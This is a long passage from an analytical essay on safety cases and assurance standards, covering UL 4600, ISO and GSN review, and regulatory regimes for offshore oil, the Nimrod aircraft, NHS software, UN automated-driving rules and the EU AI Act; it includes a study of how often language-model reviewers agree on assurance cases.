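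TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives engineers information but sets no requirements. DIN, the German standards body, describes part 1 of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a set of requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. BSI describes part 2 as guidance. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples, and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. ISO and IEC are turning advice about AI safety measures into requirements, even though the older standards state no level of effectiveness for those requirements to match.

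### Assessment

ANSI/UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), already required a safety case based on claims. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that UL 4600 gives criteria for assessing a safety case without prescribing what the case looks like. The standard contains long lists of prompts, or topics for developers to consider, and doesn't oblige them to use any other particular standard. It also lets them attach safety performance indicators to individual claims.

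The summary in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls UL 4600's requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Design teams are expected to add items to the prompt lists to suit their product and its surroundings. An assessor can reject a case that ignores a required topic, but can't accept one merely because it covers every topic. UL 4600 therefore suits a rule like section 17 of the British Act, on approved codes.

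The GSN standard contains a review procedure as well as a notation. According to Yu and colleagues, the reviewer first traces how the claims connect to the evidence, and next looks for structural errors such as circular arguments. The reviewer then checks that the case is clear and complete enough to judge. Finally, the reviewer tries to defeat the argument, which takes the most expertise.

A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument, and GSN has symbols for two kinds. A rebuttal is a counter-argument with its own support, such as a customer's records of Bert's robot missing people in the rain. An undercutting defeater is a fact that weakens the reasoning without showing that the claim is false. Bert's test dates are an example, because summer tests give little evidence about winter performance, even if the robot happens to work well then. A standard could require every manufacturer to record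 the defeaters it considered and how it answered them. An assessor who had never seen the robot could then start from that record.

Joshua Clymer and co-authors, who wrote an influential early paper on safety cases for frontier AI, go further and propose that reviewers consider a separate "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't show that using both would fail, but recording defeaters inside the assurance case is simpler because each doubt stays next to the claim it affects.

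The table gives the editions of these documents. A developer may need several of them. For example, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines two standards because older ones on vehicle faults and performance limits are not enough for highly automated driving.

| Document | Edition and status | What it mainly fixes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 | 2022 | Form |
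| GSN standard | Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 text | Form, and the steps of a review |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Published by 2022 | Form, within a wider development process |
| AMLAS | 2021 | Argument patterns for a machine-learning model |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024; due for revision | Evidence |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | January 2024; successor in preparation | Evidence, mainly safety measures |
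| ANSI/UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Assessment |

The third edition of UL 4600 added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, only 14 months after publishing it. However, agreeing on the new text of a standard is much harder than deciding to revise it.

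### Would two assessors agree?

Adler and Klaes write that, ideally, different auditors would always reach the same result about the same assurance case. The ExamAI workshop identified the lack of agreed criteria as an obstacle, but the project did not measure how often auditors disagree.

One possible remedy is to calculate a figure for confidence in the argument and accept the case if the figure is high enough. Adler and Klaes cite a review of such techniques that found "no plausible justification for relying on one of these techniques" in decisions about which critical systems to deploy.

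It is easy to see how such a calculation could mislead. Clause C depends on six sub-claims. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each one and multiplies the six figures, which gives:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

Multiplying the figures is valid only if the sub-claims are independent. If one underlying doubt, such as a poor survey of the yard, affected all six equally, the right answer could be as high as 95%. If no two sub-claims could fail together, it would be 70%. Worse, if the manufacturer forgot the sub-claim about software updates, the assessor would multiply only five figures and get 77%, so the score would rise even though the argument had a new gap.

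None of this affects the 95% confidence level for the 30,000 detection trials, because that figure comes from counting trials and anyone can check it. The problem arises when an assessor assigns a number to a judgement, such as whether the manufacturer has thought of every hazard, and then treats that number as a measurement.

Yu and colleagues produced figures on agreement, although their reviewers were language models. They took four published assurance cases, including one for a pump that gives patients painkillers and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed each case against the four steps of the GSN procedure and rated it from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The researchers tried three sets of instructions: a description of the step, the same description with a detailed procedure, and both with an example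 of a finished review. They ran each combination five times and collected 960 reviews.

The average ratings were fairly close, between 2.5 and 3.75. To find out whether the models agreed about individual cases, the researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the proportion of pairs of ratings that match, and *P*ₑ is the proportion that would match by chance. Complete agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The study reports 12 values, one for each combination of review step and instructions. They range from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine are negative, so the models agreed about as often as they would by chance.

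Detailed instructions made the reviews more informative but hardly affected agreement between reviewers. One of the researchers rated each review from 1 (totally informative) to 5 (uninformative). Average ratings were between 2.65 and 3.65 with the plain description, and between 1.1 and 2.05 with the detailed procedure. Averaged over the four review steps, kappa rose only from −0.09 to roughly zero. A standard that spells out how to review a case may therefore improve the reports without leading reviewers to the same verdicts.

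The study has several weaknesses as evidence about assessors. Fleiss' kappa treats ratings of 2 and 3 as a complete mismatch, just like ratings of 1 and 5. The study covered only four cases, and newer models might agree more. The researchers also had no agreed list of the real flaws in each case, so they couldn't calculate how many each model found. The models' output included both useful comments and obvious errors. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the pump's safety case offered no support for its claim that the pump prevents overdoses. But models sometimes referred to parts of a case that didn't exist, or failed to list all the duplicate labels, which a simple program could find reliably.

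Human experts may well agree more often than these models did. A standards body could find out by planting known flaws in a few assurance cases and sending copies to several assessors. It should measure how often the assessors agree and how many flaws they find, because two assessors could agree to accept Bert's case when neither has thought of rain. Until someone runs such a trial, legislators shouldn't assume that a standard for assessment will make verdicts consistent. They can still reduce the room for disagreement by setting the acceptance criterion in law, since assessors who agree on the evidence may otherwise disagree about how many injuries are acceptable.

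### Should arguments harden into standards?

Clymer and co-authors also suggest turning safety-case arguments into hard standards. Once experts have accepted an argument several times, a standard could save the next developer from writing it again and the next assessor from judging it from scratch. Both would also know in advance what counts as enough.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this defeats the purpose of a safety case. Hard standards are rigid, while a safety case should change throughout the system's life, from the first design decisions to retirement. Regulators adopted safety cases as part of a goal-setting approach because they wanted arguments that suited each system. If all developers have to use the same argument, they are back to following prescriptive rules.

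A standard can require an argument for every claim without restricting what that argument can be. Both sides seem to treat "the argument" as a single thing that is either fixed or flexible, but there is little to disagree about on form. Even Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyberattack framework for breaking a convention of form. A standard can also require developers to update the case after every significant change, which makes the document less static.

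The same applies to much of the assessment. A standard can require an independent reviewer to search for defeaters and still let the developer choose any argument that survives the search. UL 4600 shows that a standard can be demanding and still leave developers this freedom. Philip Koopman, who worked on its first edition, told Underwriters Laboratories that the approach helps ensure safety "without overly constraining the use of this quickly evolving technology". He has an interest in the standard's reputation, but the text supports him, because it requires a safety case and leaves its structure open.

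Argument patterns and evidence are harder to fix, and whether a standard can do so safely depends on the system. The reasoning about a robot's brakes is much the same for every robot, and wet concrete will be as slippery in ten years as it is now, so a committee can safely fix a brake test. For a frontier AI model, a developer might argue that the model is safe because it can't carry out a cyberattack, and cite a set of tasks that the model failed. If a standard fixed this argument, any model that failed those tasks could go on sale. But Lee and colleagues explain that such models can show new abilities after fine-tuning or with different prompts, and that suppliers may update them without the knowledge of the company using them. A fixed set of tasks could therefore go out of date without anyone noticing.

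Feakins and colleagues also object that arguments of this kind begin too late. An aeroplane is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. A standard based on tests at release would give a developer no credit for removing dangerous material from the training data, and no reason to do it if the model would pass anyway. Feakins and colleagues are right, for now, to resist fixed evidence for frontier AI.

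Committees can keep the parts of a standard that age quickly in separate documents, so that when a method changes they can replace one part without reopening the rest. ISO (2026) lists proposals to divide PAS 8800, with a first part for definitions and a second for general requirements that don't depend on the AI technology or the application. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning.

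Dividing a standard in this way doesn't keep the four subjects completely separate, however, because a rule about evidence can determine the argument. Suppose a company builds a yard robot that finds people through radio tags in their safety vests, which Clause C allows. If a standard required 30,000 trials with dummies in rain and darkness, the authority would learn almost nothing from the results. The robot would detect every tagged dummy in any weather, but it would still run into a lorry driver who had left his vest in the cab.

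The committee could avoid this by making its evidence rules depend on what the manufacturer claims. If the case relies on a camera, the trials must include rain and darkness. If it relies on tags, the manufacturer must measure how many people in real yards wear them. If it relies on something the committee has never seen, the manufacturer must propose its own evidence and explain why it is sufficient. Most manufacturers would use a familiar argument and get a fixed test for it, so only those with an unusual argument would have to persuade an assessor from the beginning.

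## What happened where safety cases became compulsory

Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965. Public authorities have since made safety cases compulsory in several other fields. The table compares four of these regimes.

| Regime | Where the claims are | What fills in the detail | Who judges the case | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
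| Offshore oil and gas, UK | Regulations under the 1974 Act | The regulator's guidance, and separate regulations on subjects such as fire | The regulator, before the installation operates | No repeat of the disaster that led to the duty, for reasons that remain uncertain |
| Nimrod aircraft, UK | The Ministry of Defence's own rules | A defence standard | The ministry's project team, advised by a contractor | The case missed a fatal hazard |
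| Health software, England | The standards, because the statute has none | The same standards and their guidance | The manufacturer and the health organisation, and NHS England for some products | Safety officers report poor compliance |
| Automated driving, UN | Two international vehicle regulations | A guidance document | An approval authority or another designated assessor | None yet |

### Offshore oil and gas

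On 6 July 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed one of its safety valves. Gas condensate leaked from the fitting that covered the gap, then exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha, gas pipelines burst in the heat, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, concluded that this was the most probable sequence of events in *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990).

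Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator. He also wanted regulations that set intermediate goals on particular hazards, because he didn't expect the safety case to be enough by itself. He wanted HSE to take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

The first safety case regulations followed in 1992. They required operators to demonstrate that they had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and had reduced the risks, or would reduce them, to the lowest reasonably practicable level. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2005) replaced them in April 2006. A third version has applied to the territorial sea and the British continental shelf since 19 July 2015, according to HSE's official guidance, *The Offshore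 Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015).

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) imposes the duty that, of the four, is closest to what Adler and Kläs recommend. A safety case must contain "sufficient particulars to demonstrate" a short list of claims. These are that the company's management system is adequate to ensure that it obeys safety law and manages its contractors satisfactorily, that it has adequate arrangements for audits, and that it has identified the major accident hazards, evaluated the risks and arranged to control them. These claims support a broader, unstated one, that the installation is safe enough, and nearly every sound argument that an oil platform is safe would need them.

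The 1992 regulations listed reasonable practicability among the things a safety case had to demonstrate. The later versions instead take the acceptance criterion from the relevant statutory provisions, which include the general duties of the 1974 Act, so someone who reads only the 2015 regulations would not learn how much risk may remain.

HSE supplies much of the detail about how to write the case. Its *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* is not compulsory, but an operator that follows it will normally have done enough to comply. HSE's *Safety cases* lists further information sheets, including one on risk assessment and one on which changes to an installation are "material" and so require a revised case. The regulations define a safety case by the information it contains, and don't require a diagram of claims or an explicit chain of reasoning. An operator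 could submit hundreds of pages of description and leave the inspector to work out the argument. Inspectors get much of the argument by asking questions and by holding the operator to the word "demonstrate", whereas ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 would have the structure of the document set it out.

An operator may not run an installation until the authority has accepted its safety case, and the operator must then follow the procedures the case describes. This second rule gives the document legal force. If the case requires a technician to test the gas detectors every month and nobody does, the operator may be breaking the law even if no gas escapes.

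HSE had accepted a case for every existing installation by November 1995, and in the 33 years since the first regulations took effect, no accident on a British installation has come close to Piper Alpha. Supporters of safety cases often cite this record, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that, without any reform, such a disaster would have happened once every 30 years on average. The chance of 33 years without one would be:

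e^(−33/30) ≈ 0.33

If the reforms had halved the risk, the chance of such a good record would be about 0.58, less than twice the chance if the risk had not changed.

The safety case also came with other reforms, including a change of regulator and new regulations on fire, explosion and evacuation. In 1989, before any safety case was due, the government ordered operators to fit emergency shut-off valves to pipelines. This prescriptive rule targeted the kind of gas fire that destroyed Piper Alpha, and the accident record doesn't show its effect separately from that of the safety cases.

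Smaller incidents provide more data. In 2003 two men died when gas escaped inside a leg of Shell's Brent Bravo platform. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found that many operators had neglected the maintenance of equipment essential for safety, although HSE had accepted all their safety cases. HSE has kept a record of oil and gas leaks since 1992. In 2010 the industry set out to halve them within three years, and it very nearly succeeded. The legal duty hardly changed in those years, so the improvement probably came from the industry's campaign, though a good safety case may have helped a company decide which leaks to tackle. Leak counts also depend on honest reporting, and even a platform with few leaks can have one that ignites.

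### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct next to a fuel tank. This type of aircraft had entered service in 1969, and the danger had been in its design for decades.

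BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, and the Ministry of Defence's project team had compiled a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified when it presented its work as finished, and it did not tell the ministry how many remained. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports. The project team then closed the remaining hazards without checking them properly. Late in 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, but nobody reopened the safety case's argument in response.

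Most of the fault with the Nimrod safety case was in the practice. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. The definition of a safety case is hard to blame. The ministry's version, which Feakins and colleagues quote, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given application and environment, and the Nimrod document did not meet that description. The defence standard also included the relevant method, which was to keep a log of hazards and assess each one.

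But the rules did contribute in two ways. First, they let the project team accept the case, even though the team also had to keep the Nimrods flying within its budget. The team didn't have to convince a regulator outside the chain of command, and QinetiQ was working for the team it was supposed to challenge. Second, the rules called for the case long after the aircraft had entered service. An offshore operator has to stop production if it has no accepted case, but the Nimrods kept flying during the years BAE and the ministry spent writing the Nimrod case, so gaps in it didn't ground the aircraft.

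Haddon-Cave proposed an independent aviation regulator rather than a return to design rules, and the ministry established the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. He also wanted shorter documents that the people who operate the aircraft would help to write and could understand, and he wanted them renamed "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger. The ministry did not adopt the new name. It was probably right to give priority to the regulator, since engineers who didn't read the safety case were unlikely to read it under a new name.

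### Health software in England

Suppose a hospital buys prescribing software that, under heavy load, sometimes shows a doctor the previous patient's record. The manufacturer should have foreseen this failure and designed a safeguard, and the hospital should know whether its doctors will notice a wrong name during a busy night shift. England therefore has two standards that each require a safety case, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the software.

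The legal basis is section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, a general power to publish standards on how health and care bodies process information. The section doesn't mention safety cases, clinical hazards or acceptable risk. NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* nevertheless describes compliance with both standards as mandatory under the Act, and the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that it is legally required. The 2012 version of the section only obliged health bodies to "have regard to" such standards. Parliament voted for a stronger duty to comply in 2022, and in 2025 it passed another Act to extend the power to IT suppliers. Before that, the pressure on manufacturers to comply came mostly from their customers, who could refuse to buy software without a safety case.

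The standards set out the process in detail. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must manage clinical risks in proportion to their size, keep safety documents and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. The main documents are a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. Each standard comes with guidance on possible ways to meet it, but users choose how to do so.

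For some products that NHS England assures itself, its Clinical Safety Group reviews these documents before issuing an authority to release the software, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. Otherwise, the manufacturer's own safety officer and managers approve the manufacturer's case, and the hospital's safety officer deals with the hospital's. The manufacturer also sets out in its plan which clinical risks it will accept. So neither Parliament nor the standard sets a limit on how often a doctor may see the wrong record. A statute without a safety claim is likely to produce this arrangement.

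There is little evidence about results. Mediformatica's *DCB0160 standard*, a digest of trade news, includes a January 2025 report in which clinical safety officers warned that health organisations' past failure to comply could endanger patients. The officers have a professional interest in stronger compliance, but they are also well placed to know which safety cases are missing. No figures link the standards to the number of patients harmed, and a national count of incidents couldn't show whether safety cases work if many hospitals never wrote the required ones.

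Both standards are still in force but are being revised. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) lists DCB0129 as active, in an edition published on 7 June 2018, and NHS England gives the same date and status for DCB0160. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation that drew on 11 focus groups ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The trade news site HTN reports that the consultation asked whether other risk management standards should replace the current ones. One reason for the review is that developers now release changes in short cycles instead of finishing a product and then handing it over.

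NHS England can rewrite the rules on updates without a new Act, although it has taken eight years to get this far. The standards also differ from ISO or CEN standards in who writes them. *Identifying applicable rules and regulations*, by Turpin and White, places health service standards outside the formal standards landscape. The body that publishes them is also a major buyer of the software, so it can get suppliers to cooperate but may be reluctant to reject a product its hospitals need.

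### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 put the safety case in the legal text. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the drafts, describes a documented safety case made up of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The manufacturer must use it to demonstrate that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules cover systems that do all the driving within stated conditions, including those that can ask a person to take over.

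The UN vehicle forum's session reports confirm that this choice was deliberate. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reprints the report.

There are two sets of rules because there are two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The matching Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into law. The US road safety agency asked for public comments on the draft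 in January 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). Canada may adapt the text in future, according to Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation automated driving systems*.

As of October 2026, nobody can know how well this duty works, because the June vote did not bring Regulation 185 into force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends on 30 January 2027. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared the regulation, also expects January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

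The same group of experts is writing a guidance document that will provide the detail. A May 2026 draft covers the safety case, testing and monitoring, and explains the requirements without adding new ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers can still use private standards such as UL 4600 to prepare their cases. One aim of the guidance is to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

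Mutual recognition makes that aim urgent. Under the 1958 agreement, approval in one country lets a manufacturer sell in others, so a manufacturer with a weak safety case needs to convince only one authority. Suppose each authority had a 20% chance of accepting that case by mistake, independently of the rest. A manufacturer that tried three authorities would have a 49% chance of approval (1 − 0.8³). The authorities inform each other about refusals, which makes this strategy harder, and they would probably miss some of the same flaws, which would also lower the manufacturer's chance. But in any regime with many assessors, the most lenient one can determine the level of safety for everybody.

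One dispute during the drafting shows why the legal text needs precise definitions. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the effects of AI on animals, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviour among the situations a vehicle must handle, in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting. Changing the definition would also change the top-level claim, because a manufacturer would have to argue that its system was safe for more kinds of road user. Guidance could not make that change without adding an obligation.

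### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known case against these duties in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. She wants them to try to show that it is unsafe instead. A team that had to show how the yard robot could run somebody over would probably have thought of heavy rain long before Bert did.

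The Nimrod fits this objection closely, and Leveson used it as an example. Haddon-Cave had warned that safety cases could become self-fulfilling prophecies. But confirmation bias doesn't explain everything that went wrong, because the engineers had listed many hazards and left them open, so they had at least considered that the aircraft might be dangerous. They then left the work unfinished, and others didn't read it.

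She also objects that regulators adopted safety cases without much evidence that they work better than the alternatives. She points to fields with good safety records under more prescriptive systems, such as commercial aviation and the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines. The navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, which requires strict design rules, documented evidence for every critical part and frequent audits. It has lost no submarine certified under the programme. If losses had continued at the old rate of one every three years, the chance of none in the 48 years before Leveson wrote would have been about one in nine million (e⁻¹⁶).

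This is much stronger evidence of a real improvement than the offshore record, because submarines used to sink so often. It still doesn't prove that the programme caused the improvement, since submarines built after 1963 were better in many other ways. SUBSAFE resembles a safety case in that its auditors demand objective evidence for each claim about a submarine, as a good reviewer of an assurance case would. The main difference is that the navy has fixed most of the argument in advance, which it can do because it builds similar submarines for decades.

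Defenders of safety cases have answered the first objection by changing the method. John Rushby, in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), discusses defeaters and active challenge by reviewers as ways to counter confirmation bias. A safety case author who must record defeaters does part of what Leveson asks for, but still works for the company and can choose defeaters that are easy to answer. The remedy therefore depends on giving someone outside the company the time and the right to add other defeaters.

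Another reply is that critics are describing bad safety cases. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made, which they say happens when companies do safety cases incorrectly. They cite Tim Kelly, who developed much of the modern method and in 2008 criticised safety cases that end up as "shelf-ware".

Feakins and colleagues give the same reply to two critics of safety cases for frontier AI. Ryan Greenblatt argues that such cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people reason worse) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Bowen and co-authors worry that an evaluator needs to confirm only one compelling case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable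 reading of the ministry's rules, which require safety work throughout an aircraft's or weapon's life.

Defenders of safety cases are right about the rules, but the Nimrod was subject to rules of that kind. If every failure is attributed to a safety case done incorrectly, no failure can count against the method. Their reply is convincing only if they can say beforehand what a proper case looks like and a regulator can recognise an improper one before the accident. Haddon-Cave's findings suggest that a regulator could have done so with the Nimrod, since counting the open hazards would have given enough reason to stop the process. A regulator would have found it much harder to catch a case that closed every hazard with plausible but mistaken reasoning.

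### What the record allows anyone to conclude

No one has run a controlled comparison of similar companies with and without a compulsory safety case. For a NASA-commissioned study, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They organised the results into seven claimed benefits, with the evidence for and against each. Such a survey can explain how safety cases might prevent accidents, but it can't measure how many they have prevented.

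The Nimrod accident showed that a compulsory safety case does not guarantee that someone will find the fatal hazard. But one failure is weak evidence of how often the method works, because the public hears about failures far more often than successes. A government will order an inquiry into an aircraft that burned, but few people outside the company will ever hear that an engineer writing a safety case noticed a hot duct beside a fuel tank and prevented a fire.

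Investigators can also learn about causes by following a single case step by step. Haddon-Cave could identify the meetings at which people might have noticed the open hazards, and who should have asked about them. These findings support a conclusion about independent review even without a second Nimrod fleet to compare. They don't show that independent review explains the better record offshore, because oil platforms and military aircraft differ in many ways besides their regulators.

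Researchers could have obtained better evidence in the 1990s by comparing leaks on each offshore platform before and after HSE accepted its safety case with leaks on platforms still waiting for acceptance. HSE accepted the cases one after another in the years up to November 1995, and was already recording leaks. Researchers would have had to allow for well-run platforms probably being accepted first, and two years of data might have been too little to detect a modest effect.

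The UN rules offer another opportunity to measure the effect of making safety cases compulsory. Countries will probably apply the rules at different times, and manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report the results. If governments agreed on a common measure, such as serious injuries per million miles on similar roads, researchers could compare the same vehicle model in countries with and without the duty. They would also need figures from before the duty began. In countries that apply Regulation 185 from the start, that period ends at the end of January 2027.

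## The EU AI Act and Machinery Regulation as sources of claims

The UN rules on automated driving state a top-level claim and require a safety case for it. The two EU laws that matter most for AI in machines are less direct. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers machines in general and replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) points out that neither law mentions assurance arguments, the paper's term for safety cases. But both laws contain statements that a manufacturer has to support, and some of these could serve as claims.

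The AI Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for listed uses, such as ranking job applicants. The second is AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, if the AI affects safety and the product needs third-party assessment. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer.

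### Sorting the AI Act's requirements

Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17 of the EU AI Act contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. Some apply to the system itself, some to how the provider works, and others prescribe an artefact, such as a document or a log.

| Article | Requirement, in brief | Type | Possible place in an assurance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall | System | Top-level claim |
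| 9 | The provider manages risk throughout the system's life | Process | Support for the claim that no hazard is missing |
| 10 | Training, validation and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative | Process | Support for claims about test results |
| 11 | Technical documentation demonstrates compliance | Artefact | The document that could contain the case |
| 12 | The system records events automatically | Artefact | Data for safety performance indicators |
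| 13 | Instructions enable the deployer to use the system properly | Artefact | Support for assumptions about the user |
| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively | System | One way to control a hazard |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are appropriate | System | Sub-claims |
| 17 | The provider has a quality management system | Process | Support for trusting the evidence |

Only the requirement on remaining risk could be the top-level claim of a safety case, because it describes an outcome for the whole system and doesn't favour any design. It could also be the top-level claim of a case about recruitment software, where the main danger is discrimination, because the Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a risk.

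In the argument, the claim that a system meets Article 15's accuracy requirement belongs below the claim about remaining risk, rather than beside it at the top level, because what accuracy is "appropriate" depends on what happens after an error. A camera that misses one passenger in 100 may be good enough for a lift door if a separate sensor stops the door from closing, but the same camera would be dangerous as the only protection on a fast robot.

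The rule on training data is a good example of the lower-level requirements that Adler and Kläs warned about in their article for KAN. Perhaps one person in fifty crouches in a real yard, but a manufacturer might use training images in which one in three does, because the model needs many examples to learn the posture. An assessor who took "sufficiently representative" literally could object to this imbalance, even though it makes the robot safer. The requirement is easier to defend for test data, since nearly every argument relies on the assumption that the trials resemble real use.

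Human oversight is also a means that suits some systems better than others. At 30 kilometres per hour, the yard robot travels more than eight metres a second, so a supervisor with a stop button would rarely prevent a collision. Article 14 allows for this by requiring oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context. But the provider must still design some form of oversight, even if the safety argument depends entirely on automatic braking.

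Adler and Kläs would probably also consider the rules on logs, instructions and quality management too low-level to be safety claims, though legislators can still justify them as aids to enforcement.

Article 11 of the AI Act comes closest to the duty to demonstrate in Britain's offshore regulations. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the article in July 2026. The technical documentation must still "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies with the requirements", and must let authorities and notified bodies assess this. But because the provider has to demonstrate compliance with a list of requirements, it could write one chapter per article and never explain how meeting the requirements together makes the product safe. A standard could prevent this by requiring providers to put the claim about remaining risk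 at the top and to show how compliance with the other articles supports it.

The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to create a simplified documentation form for small and medium-sized companies, and requires notified bodies to accept it. If the form had fields for claims, assumptions and reasons, small manufacturers would have a free template for an assurance case instead of another checklist of documents.

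### From "acceptable" to a decision

Article 9 of the AI Act requires measures that leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who judges. The provider will have to judge first, and a notified body or authority may later disagree. The article gives them no test for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

Another part of the article requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". This resembles the British duty to do what is reasonably practicable, but without the comparison with cost. Adding a tenth camera to the yard robot is technically feasible, so the article, read literally, could require it. Under the Edwards test, the manufacturer could stop adding cameras once the cost became grossly disproportionate. Neither test establishes whether the remaining risk is low enough.

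The Act requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose", but it leaves the choice of threshold to the provider. If the same rule applied to yard robots, Anna might allow one missed person in 10,000 demands and Bert one in 100. To show with 95% confidence that their robots met these limits, Anna would need about 30,000 trials without a miss and Bert would need 299. Suppose each sold forty robots, and each robot faced 500 demands a week. If the robots performed exactly at their limits, Anna's would miss about two people a week and Bert's about 200. Both manufacturers could still truthfully write that they had met a threshold defined in advance.

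The table shows what an assessor would still need in order to decide between them.

| Assessor's question | What Article 9 provides | What someone must add |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazards count? | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | A list of typical hazards for the product |
| Under what conditions? | Intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | The light, weather, ground and behaviour that tests must cover |
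| What should the provider measure? | Metrics defined in advance | Definitions of a demand and a miss |
| How much risk may remain? | An acceptable amount | A limit, or a comparison with current practice |
| How do the hazards add up? | The overall risk must also be acceptable | A method for combining them |
| How strong must the evidence be? | Thresholds expressed as probabilities | A confidence level and a minimum number of trials |
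| When must the provider reassess? | Throughout the system's life | A list of changes that call for new trials |

The row on adding up hazards is easy to overlook. Suppose a robot has five independent hazards, each with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of seriously injuring someone, and the provider considers each acceptable. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

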